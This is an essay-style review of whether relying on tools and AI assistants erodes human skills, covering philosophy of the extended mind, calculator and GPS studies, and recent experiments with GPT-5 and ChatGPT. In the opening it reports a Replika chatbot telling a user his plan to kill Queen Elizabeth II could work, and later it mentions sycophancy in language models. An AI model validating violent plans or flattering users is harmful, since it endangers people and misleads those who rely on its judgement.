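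Osler's main worry is that a chatbot is both a notebook and a conversation partner. Jaswant Singh Chail told his Replika companion chatbot that he was a trained assassin and planned to kill Queen Elizabeth II. The chatbot told him that he was well trained and that the plan could work, and in December 2021 he went to Windsor Castle with a loaded crossbow. The chatbot had encouraged a delusion that Otto's notebook could only have stored. Chail had been seriously ill, however, so we can't infer much about ordinary users from his case.

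### Other people's skills

One argument compares relying on tools to the division of labour. Everyone already depends on other people's skills, and we don't call a patient enfeebled because she needs a surgeon to take out her appendix. People get good at some things by giving up most others. In *The Wealth of Nations* (1776), the economist Adam Smith described a workshop where ten people divided the steps of making pins and produced about 48,000 a day. He doubted that any of them could have made even 20 a day alone.

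The same argument applies to mental skills. Clark and Chalmers mention the basketball coach John Wooden, who rarely remembered names. His wife Nell, who rarely forgot them, recognised people for him at 36 national tournaments in a row. If relying on her did him no harm, it isn't obvious why relying on a machine would have.

Relying on machines differs from relying on other people in several ways. When Wooden left names to his wife, someone still knew them, but Russell fears that nobody will keep the skills that people leave to machines. People who divide up their work also need each other, so a baker has some hold over her dentist, but she has none over a machine. Kulveit and colleagues have a similar fear about states that no longer need their citizens' work. And a thousand accountants make different mistakes, but an AI model that replaced them could make the same mistake for every client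 at once.

Smith himself thought the division of labour could go too far. He expected people who spent their lives on a few simple operations to lose the habit of thinking, and he wanted governments to help pay for schools to prevent it. The argument therefore supports depending on others for most things, as long as people keep some general abilities.

### Computers as partners

The psychologist Licklider (1960), in *Man-Computer Symbiosis*, proposed a division of labour between people and computers. In 1957 he had recorded how he spent his working hours, and found that about 85% of his "thinking" time went on getting ready to think. He once spent several hours putting six sets of speech measurements into comparable form, and then saw what he needed to know in a few seconds. He was the only subject, and he hoped that he wasn't typical.

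Licklider wanted people to set goals, suggest hypotheses and judge results, while computers did the routine work. He compared this partnership to the fig tree and the insect that pollinates it, neither of which can reproduce without the other. He contrasted the partnership with automated systems in which the remaining workers mostly did what engineers had failed to automate.

He conceded that machines might eventually outdo people at most kinds of thinking, and guessed that the partnership might last 15 years, or 10, or 500. He doesn't discuss one problem with his plan, which is that routine work can be good training. A young researcher who has never plotted a graph by hand may be slower to notice when a computer has plotted one wrongly.

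In *Augmenting Human Intellect*, the engineer Engelbart (1962) paid more attention to how the person would develop. *A Conceptual Framework for the Augmentation of Man's Intellect* (Engelbart, 1963) describes his aim as "increasing the capability of a man to approach a complex problem situation". He treated a person's ability as the product of a system made up of the person and their language, tools, methods and training. To show how much tools matter, he tied a pencil to a brick and tried to write with it. If every pencil had been that clumsy, he argued, people would have written less and might have developed different ways of thinking.

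Engelbart proposed a workstation with a large screen, a keyboard and a pointing device. He imagined an architect changing a design on the screen and immediately seeing the consequences. Users would also store their notes as small linked pieces that they could rearrange as their ideas changed. He wanted to begin with computer programmers, because they could use the tools to build better ones. In 1968 his team demonstrated a working system that included linked text and the mouse.

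Engelbart intended people to improve along with their tools. A better tool makes new methods possible, people train in those methods, and they use what they learn to improve the tool again. He cared about what people could do with the system, so he could have accepted a decline in what they could do without it, but they would still have had to keep learning. Getting an essay from a chatbot takes almost no training, so it leaves out much of what he hoped would make people more capable.

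### Living well without being needed

If machines do eventually outdo people at most things, as Licklider expected, people might still live well. The philosopher Bernard Suits gave a well-known account of how in *The Grasshopper* (1978). He defined playing a game as a voluntary attempt to overcome unnecessary obstacles. A golfer could carry the ball to the hole and drop it in, but she accepts a rule against this because she wants to play golf. If machines met every need, people could still build houses or do science for the challenge. But Suits himself worried that many people would find life worthless if they believed they were only playing games.

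*The AI extended student mind* is an opinion piece about teaching philosophy at university. The author's students called ChatGPT a useful extension of their minds, and some prospective students complained that banning it made studying needlessly hard. The author answers that education gets its meaning from a certain deliberate inefficiency. A student who hands in an essay written by ChatGPT is a little like a golfer who carries the ball to the hole.

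In *Automation and Utopia* (2019), John Danaher thinks that most people would be better off without paid work. But he worries that automation could cut the link between people's efforts and what happens in the world, and leave them passive. He considers two remedies. People could merge with technology to keep up with the machines, or put their efforts into games and other lower-stakes pursuits. Danaher prefers the second, partly because merging with technology could reproduce much of what is bad about work and make people more dependent on machines.

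Nick Bostrom's *Deep Utopia* (2024) points out that sufficiently advanced technology could remove the practical reasons even for the things most people imagine they would do without jobs, such as exercising, raising children and learning. A pill could make people fit, for example. Bostrom thinks that life could still contain pleasure, rich experience and activities that people value for their own sake. People could also set themselves artificial goals, and some real purposes might survive because of other people. For instance, a machine can't satisfy a friend's wish that you write the speech for her wedding.

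These three philosophers make a good case that people could keep some skills and be satisfied without being needed. They say less about agency, and Russell doubts that enough people would choose difficult pursuits.

Albert Borgmann was less sure that people could choose such activities once they no longer needed them. In *Technology and the Character of Contemporary Life* (1984), he compares a wood-burning hearth with central heating. Both provide warmth, but the hearth also gave a family work to share and a place to gather. He wanted people to protect a few demanding practices, such as cooking and eating together, and accept convenience elsewhere. People who had to chop wood in winter presumably found it less appealing than those who didn't, and many families with central heating still eat together. But Borgmann explains how people could lose something they valued, such as evenings around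 the fire, without choosing to give it up.

Shannon Vallor makes a similar argument about moral skill. Following Aristotle, she holds that people become patient, honest or fair by practising, and in her 2015 article "Moral Deskilling and Upskilling in a New Machine Age" she warns that technology could take away that practice. Caring for a sick parent is exhausting, but many people learn to care well by doing it. Vallor wants carers to have help, since an exhausted carer may learn mainly resentment, and a machine that did the lifting might leave more time for kindness. Moral skill is also harder to delegate than accounting, because paying someone to be patient with your children doesn't make you a more patient parent.

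### Four conditions for harmless dependence

Suppose that someone gives up a skill because a tool now does the work. The tool might be missing when she needs it. It might be wrong without her noticing. It might stop serving her interests when she can no longer do without it. Or it might work perfectly, and she might still have lost something worth having. Her dependence is harmless if four conditions rule these out:

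1. The tool stays available.
2. Its users can detect its errors.
3. They can leave it.
4. The skill they gave up was not valuable in itself.

A tool that breaks a condition may still be worth using, but depending on it has a drawback that someone should weigh against the benefit.

The first condition covers changes to a tool as well as breakdowns. New Scientist reports that Clark, who regards offloading as neither good nor bad in itself, worries about losing access to online services, for instance in a power cut. A company can change a tool while it keeps running, and *The Epistemic Politics of AI Anthropomorphism* argues that such changes can disrupt the thinking of people who rely on it.

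The second condition limits how much skill people can give up, because they usually need some of it to check the work. To leave a tool, people need an alternative, such as a rival tool, another person or enough remaining skill to manage alone. *Brainrot* (2026), a paper on deskilling and addiction, describes the loss of skill as gradual and partial. Someone could therefore fail to notice that leaving is no longer easy.

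The conditions also have to hold for whole groups. An individual patient can stop using an AI adviser and see a doctor instead, but only while there are doctors who can work without the adviser.

A pocket calculator does well on all four. It is cheap, many companies make one, and it will work the same way next year. Most errors come from pressing the wrong key, and a rough estimate catches the big ones. Someone who multiplies 777 by 999 should expect a little under 800,000, so she will notice if the display shows 77,622, but probably not if she types 989 by mistake and gets 768,453. She can stop using the calculator whenever she likes, because the pen-and-paper method is in any school textbook. Few people miss the skill of long multiplication, and those who enjoy it can keep doing it. The main doubt is whether children need to practise arithmetic to learn later mathematics, which is a question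 to be answered from the data on calculators.

Suppose a woman asks an AI adviser whether to leave her job and how to answer a hurtful message from her sister. The adviser is available most of the time, but the company that runs it can withdraw or change it, and she may not be able to tell that its advice has changed. A copy on her own computer would be safer in this respect.

Errors are much harder to detect than with the calculator. She can't roughly estimate whether she should resign. She may not find out for years whether the advice was good, and she will never see how the other choice would have gone. The adviser may also just agree with her. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) notes that researchers have documented sycophancy in several language models, and that training on people's preferences may reinforce it. Gutoreva, Tsim and Papakonstantinou (2026), in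 *Position*, add that earlier tools supported particular mental tasks, whereas AI also evaluates the options and recommends one. If she relies on it for that, she may get worse at the judgement she needs to check its advice.

In theory, someone who relies on a chatbot for advice can stop using it at any time. But if it has years of her conversations, a friend or a rival product will have less information about her. The personalisation and trust that strengthen the case for counting the chatbot as part of her mind also make it harder for her to stop using it.

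Whether the fourth condition is met depends on what she asks. She loses little if the adviser works out her notice period. Deciding what she wants from her working life and making peace with her sister are closer to the skills that Vallor thinks people must practise for themselves. She would keep more of that practice if she wrote her own reply to her sister before asking the adviser how her sister might take it.

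## What earlier tools did to human abilities

### Calculators

Pocket calculators became cheap in the 1970s, and many parents and teachers feared that children who used them would never learn arithmetic. Researchers checked this by giving calculators to some classes and not to others, then giving everyone the same test without calculators.

*Effects of Hand-Held Calculators in Precollege Mathematics Education* (Hembree and Dessart, 1986) pooled the results of 79 studies to estimate average effects. Pupils who used calculators alongside ordinary lessons generally did as well at pencil-and-paper maths as pupils who didn't, and average pupils often did better. The exception was the fourth grade, when American children are nine or ten. In that grade, average pupils who used calculators for a long time fell behind in basic skills. Many schools teach long multiplication and division at about that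 age, so calculators may have replaced practice that the children needed. The fourth-grade result could also be due to chance, since there were 13 grades to compare.

*Effects of hand-held calculators on precollege students in mathematics classes* (Ellington, 2000) updated this work with 53 studies from 1984 to 2000. Pupils of every age and ability level did better when they could use calculators in the test. When they couldn't, low-ability pupils of all ages and average high-school pupils still improved at pencil-and-paper arithmetic, while younger average pupils and high-ability pupils got neither better nor worse. Pupils of all ages also improved at solving problems, perhaps because they spent less of each lesson on arithmetic. The result for younger average pupils combines every year up to the eighth grade, so it could hide a problem in the fourth grade.

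This is good evidence that calculators in school do little harm to unaided arithmetic and may improve it. But the teachers added calculators to traditional lessons, so the pupils were still learning to calculate by hand. We can't tell from these studies whether a child could learn algebra without ever having practised arithmetic. Ellington also had too little data to say whether pupils kept their skills. Plenty of adults have probably forgotten how to do long division, and a test at the end of a school term would not detect that.

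### Search engines

King Thamus feared that people who could look things up would stop remembering them. Sparrow, Liu and Wegner (2011) tested much the same idea in four experiments in *Google Effects on Memory*. In one, 60 students typed trivia into a computer, such as the fact that an ostrich's eye is bigger than its brain. Half believed the computer would save their typing, and half believed it would erase it. Students who expected the text to be erased recalled about 30% of the statements afterward, while the others recalled about 20%. Asking students to remember the statements made little difference.

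In another experiment, 32 students saw which folder a computer had put each statement in. The folders had dull names such as "Facts" and "Items". The students later recalled the right folder about half the time but the statement itself only about a quarter of the time.

Another experiment tested whether hard questions make people think of computers. Students answered easy or hard trivia questions and then named the colours of words on a screen. They took longer to name the colours of words such as "Google", especially after hard questions, which suggested that they were already thinking of computers.

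This colour-naming result is the one that other researchers failed to reproduce. Camerer and colleagues (2018) repeated 21 social science experiments from *Nature* and *Science*, and this was among those that failed to replicate. Hesselmann (2020) tried again, following advice from the original researchers, and also found no conclusive evidence for the effect.

Neither attempt tested the memory results, which have held up somewhat better. Schooler and Storm (2021) found that people remember saved information less well, but only if they have already seen that the saving works, which is a sensible way to use memory. Storm and Stone (2015) even found that saving one file helped people learn the next.

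Even if the memory effect is real, it is not a case of deskilling, because students could evidently still memorise when they had a reason to. Those who expected the computer to erase the trivia remembered more of it than those who did not.

Fisher, Goddu and Keil (2015) found in nine experiments that people who had just searched the internet for explanations rated their own knowledge more highly than people who hadn't searched, even on subjects they hadn't looked up. Part of wisdom is knowing the limits of one's knowledge, and people who mistake what is online for their own knowledge have less reason to check what they think they know.

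### Satellite navigation

GPS navigation is a better test than trivia of whether a skill fades when people stop using it, because drivers follow its directions turn by turn, often for years. In *Habitual use of GPS negatively impacts spatial memory during self-guided navigation*, Dahmani and Bohbot (2020) studied 50 regular drivers in Montreal aged 19 to 35. They asked how many hours each driver had spent using GPS, then tested the drivers in two virtual mazes without it.

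In one maze, 12 paths lead from a central platform, with mountains, trees and pyramids in the distance. The driver sees two neighbouring paths at a time and has to learn which one leads to a hidden object. She can remember where the object lies relative to the landscape, or she can learn a rule such as "go left when I see the pyramids". The researchers then pair the paths differently, so the rule often sends her the wrong way but a mental map still works.

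Drivers with more GPS experience relied less on mental maps, noticed fewer landmarks in the other maze and drew poorer maps of it. These correlations were weak, between −0.20 and −0.26 on a scale where 0 means no relationship and −1 a perfect inverse one. The correlation with map drawing was −0.22, which means GPS experience accounts for about 5% of the differences in how well drivers drew the map. Of the 33 correlations Dahmani and Bohbot report for the whole group, nine were statistically significant by a fairly lenient test.

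About three years later, 13 of the drivers came back. Those who had used GPS most in the meantime tended to have declined most at drawing maps, with a correlation of −0.52. In the maze with 12 paths, the correlation was −0.68 for the second round of the final test but 0.05 for the first. With only 13 people, one or two unusual drivers can change such figures a lot, and Dahmani and Bohbot caution against strong conclusions.

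They still think GPS probably caused the decline. If poor navigators used GPS more, they argue, heavy users would report a worse sense of direction, but the heavy users in their study didn't. This argument assumes that people can judge their own sense of direction. In the same study, drivers who rated theirs highly did no better in one maze and made more errors in the final test of the other. *How is GPS used?*, a study of navigation habits, also cites several studies in which people who depend more on GPS report a worse sense of direction. Some people probably rely on GPS because they have always got lost.

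Ishikawa and colleagues (2008) avoided this problem by running an experiment in which people walked six routes in a city. Those who used GPS were worse at drawing the routes afterwards than those who had first walked them with a guide. The GPS users had learned less about those streets, a small case of never-skilling, but the experiment didn't test whether they had become worse at learning streets in general.

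London's taxi drivers practise navigation intensively, typically spending three or four years memorising about 25,000 streets to get a licence. Maguire and colleagues (2000) scanned 16 of them and found that the back of the hippocampus, a brain region involved in mental maps, was larger than in men who didn't drive taxis. That difference might have existed before they trained, so Woollett and Maguire (2011) followed 79 trainees and 31 other men. The 39 trainees who qualified gained grey matter in that region, while the men who failed or never trained did not.

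The skill seems to have drawbacks. Maguire, Woollett and Spiers (2006) compared taxi drivers with bus drivers, who drive in the same traffic but follow fixed routes. The taxi drivers again had more grey matter at the back of the hippocampus, but they had less at the front and were worse at redrawing a complicated figure from memory.

These studies are strong evidence that practice builds the skill, but much weaker evidence about what happens to an ordinary driver who stops reading maps, because she never memorized 25,000 streets. Woollett, Spiers and Maguire (2009) reported signs that the changes partly reverse after taxi drivers retire, but they studied very few retired drivers.

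Losing the ability to navigate without GPS can be much more serious for an Inuit hunter than for a commuter in Montreal, who can ask someone for directions. Inuit hunters traditionally find their way by wind, snowdrifts and stars. GPS can direct them along a short but unsafe route, and Dahmani and Bohbot point out that relying on it too heavily can be fatal if the device breaks down.

### Digital technology in later life

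People who got their first computers as adults have now reached the age at which dementia becomes common, so if everyday technology gradually weakened the mind, they might be expected to show it. Benge and Scullin (2025), in *A meta-analysis of technology use and cognitive aging*, reviewed studies of people over 50 and found that technology use was associated with less cognitive decline.

Benge and Scullin pooled 57 studies with 411,430 participants, whose average age was about 69 at the start. People who used computers, smartphones or the internet had 0.42 times the odds of cognitive impairment of non-users. (The odds are the number of people with a condition divided by the number without it.) If 20% of non-users were impaired, for example, about 10% of users would be. In studies that followed people over time, users had about a 26% lower rate of cognitive decline. The link remained when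 Benge and Scullin kept only the best studies.

The result is hard to reconcile with the idea that everyday technology causes dementia. The Atlanta Voice reports that none of the 136 studies in the wider review found a higher risk of impairment among users, although results for social media were inconsistent. Whether technology protects anyone is much less clear, because learning to use a smartphone takes a reasonably good memory, some money and usually someone to help, so the users may have been healthier from the start.

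A made-up example shows how strong this effect could be. Suppose that 200 out of 1,000 people aged 70 have early, undiagnosed memory decline. Only 30% of them use the internet, compared with 80% of everyone else. Over the next six years, half of those in early decline and 10% of the others become impaired, and internet use doesn't change either rate.

| | Internet users | Non-users |
|---|---|---|
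| People | 700 | 300 |
| Already in early decline | 60 | 140 |
| Impaired six years later | 94 | 86 |
| Share impaired | 13% | 29% |

The odds ratio here is 0.39, a slightly stronger link than in the real data, even though the internet has no effect on anyone.

Researchers try to remove such differences by comparing people with similar health, education and income. But Benge and Scullin (2026) report in *Does Use of Digital Technologies Help or Harm Cognition among Older Adults?* that only 22 of the studies controlled for health and 15 for socio-economic status. People also differ in whether they still work, which may affect memory. In the example, no adjustment would work unless the researchers could detect the early decline.

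Following people over time helps, but The Atlanta Voice notes that 37 of the 57 studies measured everyone only once. Even the longer studies can be ambiguous. In *Technology Activities and Cognitive Trajectories Among Community-Dwelling Older Adults*, which uses American data, people who gave up online shopping then lost memory faster. Perhaps shopping online had kept them sharp, or perhaps they gave it up because their memory was already getting worse.

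PhillyVoice reports that Sam Gilbert, a neuroscientist who co-wrote the review *Cognitive Offloading*, told The Guardian that the most likely explanation is a mixture of both. That seems right. Emailing grandchildren and learning new software could plausibly do some good, but the true benefit is probably smaller than an odds ratio of 0.42 suggests.

The participants had also learned to read maps, write letters and do sums long before they owned a computer. At most, the studies can show that technology didn't take those abilities away, which leaves open what would have happened to people who never acquired them.

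### Falling test scores

Scores on intelligence tests rose in many countries for most of the twentieth century, a trend called the Flynn effect after the researcher James Flynn. If tools had been weakening people's minds in general, scores should have fallen. More recently, they have fallen in several places.

Dworak, Revelle and Condon (2023), in *Looking for Flynn effects in a recent online U.S. adult sample*, analysed online tests that 394,378 American adults took between 2006 and 2018. Scores fell for completing patterns and for continuing series of letters and numbers. Scores for verbal reasoning changed too little to meet the researchers' threshold for a trend. Scores for mentally rotating objects, available only from 2011 to 2018, rose, which counts against the idea that satellite navigation was ruining spatial ability in general.

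The test-takers were volunteers who had found a website, and different people came each year. Later visitors may have been less able or tried less hard, so the study is weak evidence that Americans as a whole became worse at reasoning.

Norway has better data because nearly all young men used to take an ability test for military service. *Flynn effect and its reversal are both environmentally caused* (Bratsberg and Rogeberg, 2018) studied men born between 1962 and 1991. Average scores rose for men born up to about 1975 and fell for those born later. Possible explanations for the fall were that less able parents were having more children or that immigration had changed the mix of families.

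Bratsberg and Rogeberg tested this by comparing brothers. If the mix of families were all that had changed, brothers born several years apart should show no trend beyond the small disadvantage that younger brothers tend to have. But both the rise and the fall appeared within families. Since brothers have the same parents, something in the men's surroundings must have changed.

The comparison doesn't identify what changed, but Bratsberg and Rogeberg mention schooling, the media, nutrition and health as possibilities. Men born just after 1975 took the test in the mid-1990s, before Google existed and before ordinary drivers had satellite navigation, so neither can explain their scores. Calculators could have contributed a little, because they were already common and the test included arithmetic.

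The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, tested about 160,000 people aged 16 to 65 in 31 countries and economies for its latest Survey of Adult Skills, mainly in 2022 and 2023. Compared with about ten years earlier, average literacy had risen significantly only in Finland and Denmark, and had stayed about the same or fallen everywhere else with comparable data. Numeracy had risen in eight countries. If tools were the main cause of these changes, one might have expected numeracy to do worse than literacy, because people had handed over far more arithmetic to calculators and spreadsheets than reading to any machine.

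Chatbots can't explain most of these declines. The American data end in 2018, and the Norwegian men took their tests earlier. ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, when the OECD survey was already under way, so it had almost no time to affect the results. Researchers still disagree about the causes. Ageing populations and immigration can lower a country's average literacy without anyone's reading getting worse, and people may also be reading fewer long texts. Phones could contribute to that last change as entertainment that competes with books, rather than as tools that read for people.

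### How far the record applies to AI

People get worse at particular things they stop doing, which is why airlines worry about pilots who rarely fly without the autopilot. But there is little evidence that relying on tools has made people less able in general. It is therefore reasonable to start by expecting chatbots to do no more harm than calculators.

But the contrast Kulveit and colleagues draw between calculators and AI in the workplace applies at least as well to school. A calculator leaves the pupil to decide which sum to do, which is probably the part that teaches the most, and a chatbot can take that over too. Search engines also left people to read and compare the pages they found.

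Teachers could also control how pupils used calculators. They kept teaching arithmetic by hand and could take calculators away for a test. It is much harder to supervise a chatbot that a pupil uses at home for essays, physics and French.

AI also covers many more activities than earlier tools did. A driver who stops navigating still reads, writes, argues and plans, and that practice may be why losing one narrow skill has so little effect on the rest. Someone who handed all of these activities to AI would get far less practice, and earlier tools provide no evidence of what would happen then. Many small losses would not necessarily add up to a general decline, but the studies of calculators and GPS don't rule one out.

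Some of the differences favour AI. A calculator shows a child the right answer but cannot find her mistake, whereas a chatbot can ask to see her working. Dahmani and Bohbot suspect that GPS does harm mainly because drivers stop paying attention to their surroundings, and suggest that its directions could mention landmarks. Engineers can redesign a chatbot far more thoroughly to keep its users thinking, for instance by having it ask for their own attempt before it helps.

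## Experiments that give people AI help and then take it away

Researchers can test whether AI weakens a skill by letting one group work with AI and another without it, then testing both groups without it. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports three such experiments, which used OpenAI's GPT-5 and had 1,222 participants in total.

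### Fractions and reading passages

In the first experiment, 354 people recruited online in the United States tried to solve 15 fraction problems. About half of them had GPT-5 in a panel beside the first 12 problems. The researchers had given GPT-5 each problem and its solution in advance, so anyone who typed "answer?" immediately got the right answer. The panel disappeared for the last three problems. The instructions had mentioned that GPT-5 would be unavailable for some problems, but people got no warning just before it was removed. Anyone could skip a problem, and pay didn't depend on the answers, so Liu and colleagues treated skipping as a sign of giving up.

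The AI group solved 57% of the last three problems, while the people who had worked alone solved 74%. The AI group also skipped more of them, 20% versus 11%.

But these figures leave out people who failed an attention check or solved fewer than three of the first 12 problems. The researchers wanted to exclude people who couldn't do fractions, but anyone with GPT-5 could pass by copying its answers. They excluded 43 of the 163 people who worked alone and only 6 of the 191 who had AI. The AI group therefore probably kept more of its weakest members. If everyone excluded had failed all three final problems, the full AI group would have averaged about 55% and the full group that worked alone about 54%. That assumption is extreme, but the calculation shows that the exclusions could account for much of the 17-point gap.

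Liu and colleagues corrected this problem in a second experiment with 667 new people. Everyone first tried three easy problems alone, and the researchers excluded those who solved none of them or failed the attention check. This removed 12% of the AI group and 13% of the others. The people without AI also got a side panel, which showed worked solutions to the easy problems and disappeared at the same point as GPT-5. The gap shrank to 71% against 77%. The AI group again skipped more problems, but the difference was small enough that it could be due to chance.

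The third experiment used reading questions like those in the SAT, an American university entrance test. The 201 participants read two short texts that disagreed and chose how the writer of one would answer the other. They did five questions with or without GPT-5, then three alone. This time the researchers also counted any answer given in under five seconds as a skip, because nobody could have read the texts that fast.

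| Experiment | People analysed | Solved after AI help | Solved after working alone | Skipped after AI help | Skipped after working alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Fractions | 305 | 57% | 74% | 20% | 11% |
| 2. Fractions, corrected | 585 | 71% | 77% | 10% | 7% |
| 3. Reading | 168 | 76% | 89% | 8% | 1% |

The second experiment is the most reliable because it was the largest and had the fairest comparison. Its effect size was *d* = 0.20, a loss of about one problem in 17. Even this may slightly overstate the loss of ability, because one of the three final problems was one that everyone had already seen. People working alone had either solved it or seen the solution after getting it wrong, whereas many people in the AI group had presumably just copied the answer.

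A test given as soon as the help ends can't show whether any loss of skill lasts. These adults already knew how to do fractions, and ten minutes with a chatbot probably didn't erase what they had learned at school. The people who worked alone may have done better because they had just warmed up on 11 fraction problems. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that they don't know whether the effect lasts for hours or days, or whether it would grow or fade with daily use. To show deskilling, they would need to test people again later, after giving everyone time to warm up.

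### People who asked for the answer

At the end of the second experiment, Liu and colleagues asked the AI group how they had used GPT-5.

| Use of GPT-5 | People | Solved | Skipped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had no access | 277 | 77% | 7% |
| Mainly asked for answers | 189 | 65% | 13% |
| Asked for hints or explanations | 82 | 76% | 5% |
| Had access but reported not using it | 37 | 89% | 7% |

People chose for themselves how to use GPT-5, so we can't conclude that asking for answers does the damage and asking for hints is harmless. Someone who wants to finish quickly and collect the fee will ask for answers, and may also rush through the last three problems or skip them, whether or not the AI had any effect. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that this comparison is not necessarily causal. They point out that all four groups did about equally well on the easy problems at the start, but three easy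 problems are a weak test of who will keep trying at hard ones.

People who had access to GPT-5 but left it alone solved 89% of the final problems, while people who never had access solved 77%. Hardly anyone in either group had used AI, so AI can't explain the 12-point difference. It must come from the kind of person who ignores an offer of help, or from chance, since only 37 people ignored it. The difference between people without access and people who asked for answers is also 12 points, so it could also reflect who chose to ask. Researchers could settle the question by randomly assigning people to an AI that gives answers or one that gives only hints, as some trials of AI tutors do.

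### Learning something new

Liu and colleagues tested a skill that people already had. Never-skilling could be a bigger problem, because a beginner has no earlier training to fall back on. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) points out that a person can be skilled in one area and a beginner in another. For example, a professional programmer is a beginner with an unfamiliar library (a package of ready-made code).

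In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) asked 52 programmers to complete two tasks with Trio, a library for programs that do several things at once, which none of them had used before. Half, chosen at random, had a chat assistant that could write the complete solution. Everyone had up to 35 minutes for the tasks, then took a quiz about Trio without AI.

The AI group averaged 4.15 points lower on the 27-point quiz, an effect size of 0.74. The paper describes this as a 17% difference, although 4.15 is about 15% of 27. The AI group wasn't significantly faster at the tasks, partly because some people spent up to 11 minutes composing questions for the assistant. But all 26 finished, while four people without AI ran out of time.

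The gap was widest on questions about finding errors in code. People without AI had run into more errors and had to fix them alone, which was probably good practice. This skill matters because programmers increasingly check AI-written code and can rely on it safely only if they can find its mistakes.

Shen and Tamkin also watched the screen recordings to see how people had used the assistant. Twelve people relied on it to write or fix their code, and the average score in each of their groups was below 40%. Another 12 asked it for explanations or about concepts, and their groups averaged 65% or more. People chose these approaches themselves, as they did in the fraction experiment, so the difference may be due more to the programmers than to the approaches. The most successful approach was to have the assistant write the code and then ask it questions until the code made sense, but only two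 people did this.

Anthropic, the AI company that supported the research, sells coding tools, so it had no obvious reason to exaggerate the harm. The paper supports only the narrow conclusion that programmers who had AI during their first half-hour with a new library understood the library less well immediately afterwards. Goedecke, in *How does AI impact skill formation?*, objects that people are treating the paper as proof that AI makes its users slower and dumber.

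In any online experiment, people could use AI after being told not to. Between a quarter and a third did so in Shen and Tamkin's early trial runs, so for the main study they moved to a platform where they could record screens. Liu and colleagues asked people not to use other tools and made them answer in fractions to discourage calculators. But someone in their no-AI group could still have kept using a chatbot in another tab during the final problems, which would exaggerate the harm from AI.

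The evidence from logic puzzles is weaker. In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), Wu, Belem and colleagues asked 124 graduates to put six objects in order from a set of clues. Everyone worked alone for about eight minutes, then for 20 minutes with or without help, then alone again. The help came from a simulated AI that revealed the position of one object at a time and was never wrong. People earned one point for each puzzle they solved, and points were worth money. Each request for help took away 0.1 points in one group and 0.18 in another.

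| Group | Gain in correct objects per minute |
|---|---|
| No help | 1.95 |
| Expensive help | 1.66 |
| Cheap help | 1.32 |

All three groups got better at the puzzles. The difference between cheap help and no help was significant only by a very lenient test. In the final phase the groups were equally accurate, but people who had been offered cheap help took about 112 seconds per puzzle, compared with 92 for people offered none. So the help may have slowed their learning, but it didn't leave them worse than when they started. Of the 82 people who could ask for help, 33 never did, which makes any effect harder to detect.

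Wu and colleagues also found that people who spent more of their time thinking before asking for help improved more, while the number of requests made no difference. If thinking first helps, an AI system could wait for the user's own attempt before assisting. But the link was weak, and people who enjoy puzzles may think for longer and also improve faster.

### Weeks and months later

In *ChatGPT as a cognitive crutch* (2025), Barcaui waited much longer before testing people. He gave 120 business students in Brazil two weeks to prepare a ten-minute presentation on a topic in AI. A randomly chosen half could use ChatGPT, and the others could not. About 45 days later, the students took a surprise test of 20 multiple-choice questions. The ChatGPT group got 57.5% right and the others got 68.5%, an effect size of 0.68.

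This is better evidence of a lasting difference than anything in the shorter experiments, but only 85 of the 120 students took the test, and Barcaui didn't check whether the comparison group had avoided AI. Each student had prepared one topic, but the test covered all of them, so part of it may have measured what students learned from one another. He also gave no test right after the presentations. His graph shows the ChatGPT group forgetting faster, but he assumed that both groups started at 100%. The ChatGPT group may have learned less to begin with and forgotten no faster.

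They had also studied for much less time, an average of 3.2 hours compared with 5.8. A student who cared more about other courses might think that saving 2.6 hours was worth losing 11 percentage points.

The most famous study of this kind is probably *Your Brain on ChatGPT*, in which Kosmyna and colleagues (2025) asked 54 people to write essays while 32 electrodes recorded their brain activity. Eighteen people used ChatGPT, 18 used a search engine and 18 used neither. After the first essay, 15 of the ChatGPT users couldn't correctly quote anything from it, compared with two in each of the other groups. The recordings also showed weaker connections between brain regions in the ChatGPT users. Kosmyna and colleagues warned of "cognitive debt", which the news article *Your brain and ChatGPT* explains as a lack of critical engagement that affects memory, creativity and the sense of self.

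Weaker brain activity while a tool does part of the work isn't a sign of damage. The fourth and last session was the only one that could show an after-effect, because the ChatGPT users then had to write alone, while the people who had written alone got ChatGPT. Only 18 people came back for it, nine from each group. The former ChatGPT users had weaker connections between brain regions than people who had been writing alone all along.

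But the education researchers Vitomir Kovanovic and Rebecca Marrone pointed out in *The Conversation* that the people writing alone had already done so three times and had got used to it, while the former ChatGPT users were doing it for the first time. In *Your brain on ChatGPT*, an investment blog post about the study, Klement says its main weakness is the small number of participants. Stankovic and colleagues, in a formal comment on the paper, also criticise the analysis of the brain recordings and find inconsistencies in the reported results. The study provides good evidence that people remember little of an essay that ChatGPT wrote for them, but weak evidence that using ChatGPT impairs their later thinking.

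*The Productivity-Reliability Paradox* (2026) describes a longer experiment by Jošt and colleagues (2024), which followed 32 undergraduates for ten weeks as they learned React, a toolkit for building web pages. Students who relied more on AI gained less skill, though this may be partly because struggling students asked for more help.

*Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026) uses millions of records from a commercial maths platform, covering nearly three years after ChatGPT appeared. Because AI use wasn't randomly assigned, the analysis relies on the fact that AI can solve some problems more easily than others, and that students can't use it as freely under supervision. It concludes that AI reduced both the time students spent on maths problems and what they learned from them. Short experiments can't provide this kind of evidence, but the conclusion depends on the assumption that nothing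 else changed for the same problems at the same time.

Not every study finds harm. Barcaui cites Sun and colleagues (2024), who found no significant difference in programming performance between students with and without ChatGPT. Shen and Tamkin cite a study by Wiles and colleagues of consultants who did data science with AI. The consultants lost their extra ability when they no longer had the AI. This means they had learned little from the AI, but not that it had made them worse.

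### Four explanations

People may do worse after AI help simply because they practised less, and most of the experiments fit this explanation. Barcaui's ChatGPT users studied for fewer hours, and Shen and Tamkin's AI users fixed fewer errors. In an experiment by Melumad and Yun (2025), people read about a topic using either AI summaries or Google, then wrote advice for a friend. The AI users spent less time learning and gave shorter, less helpful advice.

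When Barcaui compared students who had studied for the same amount of time, the gap on his ten-point scale fell from 1.1 points to 0.65, so study time accounts for about 40% of the gap. The rest could also be due to less practice, because an hour with ChatGPT's summaries probably involves less thinking than an hour of searching through articles. If less practice is the whole explanation, AI does about as much harm as copying from a friend, and people can undo that harm by practising.

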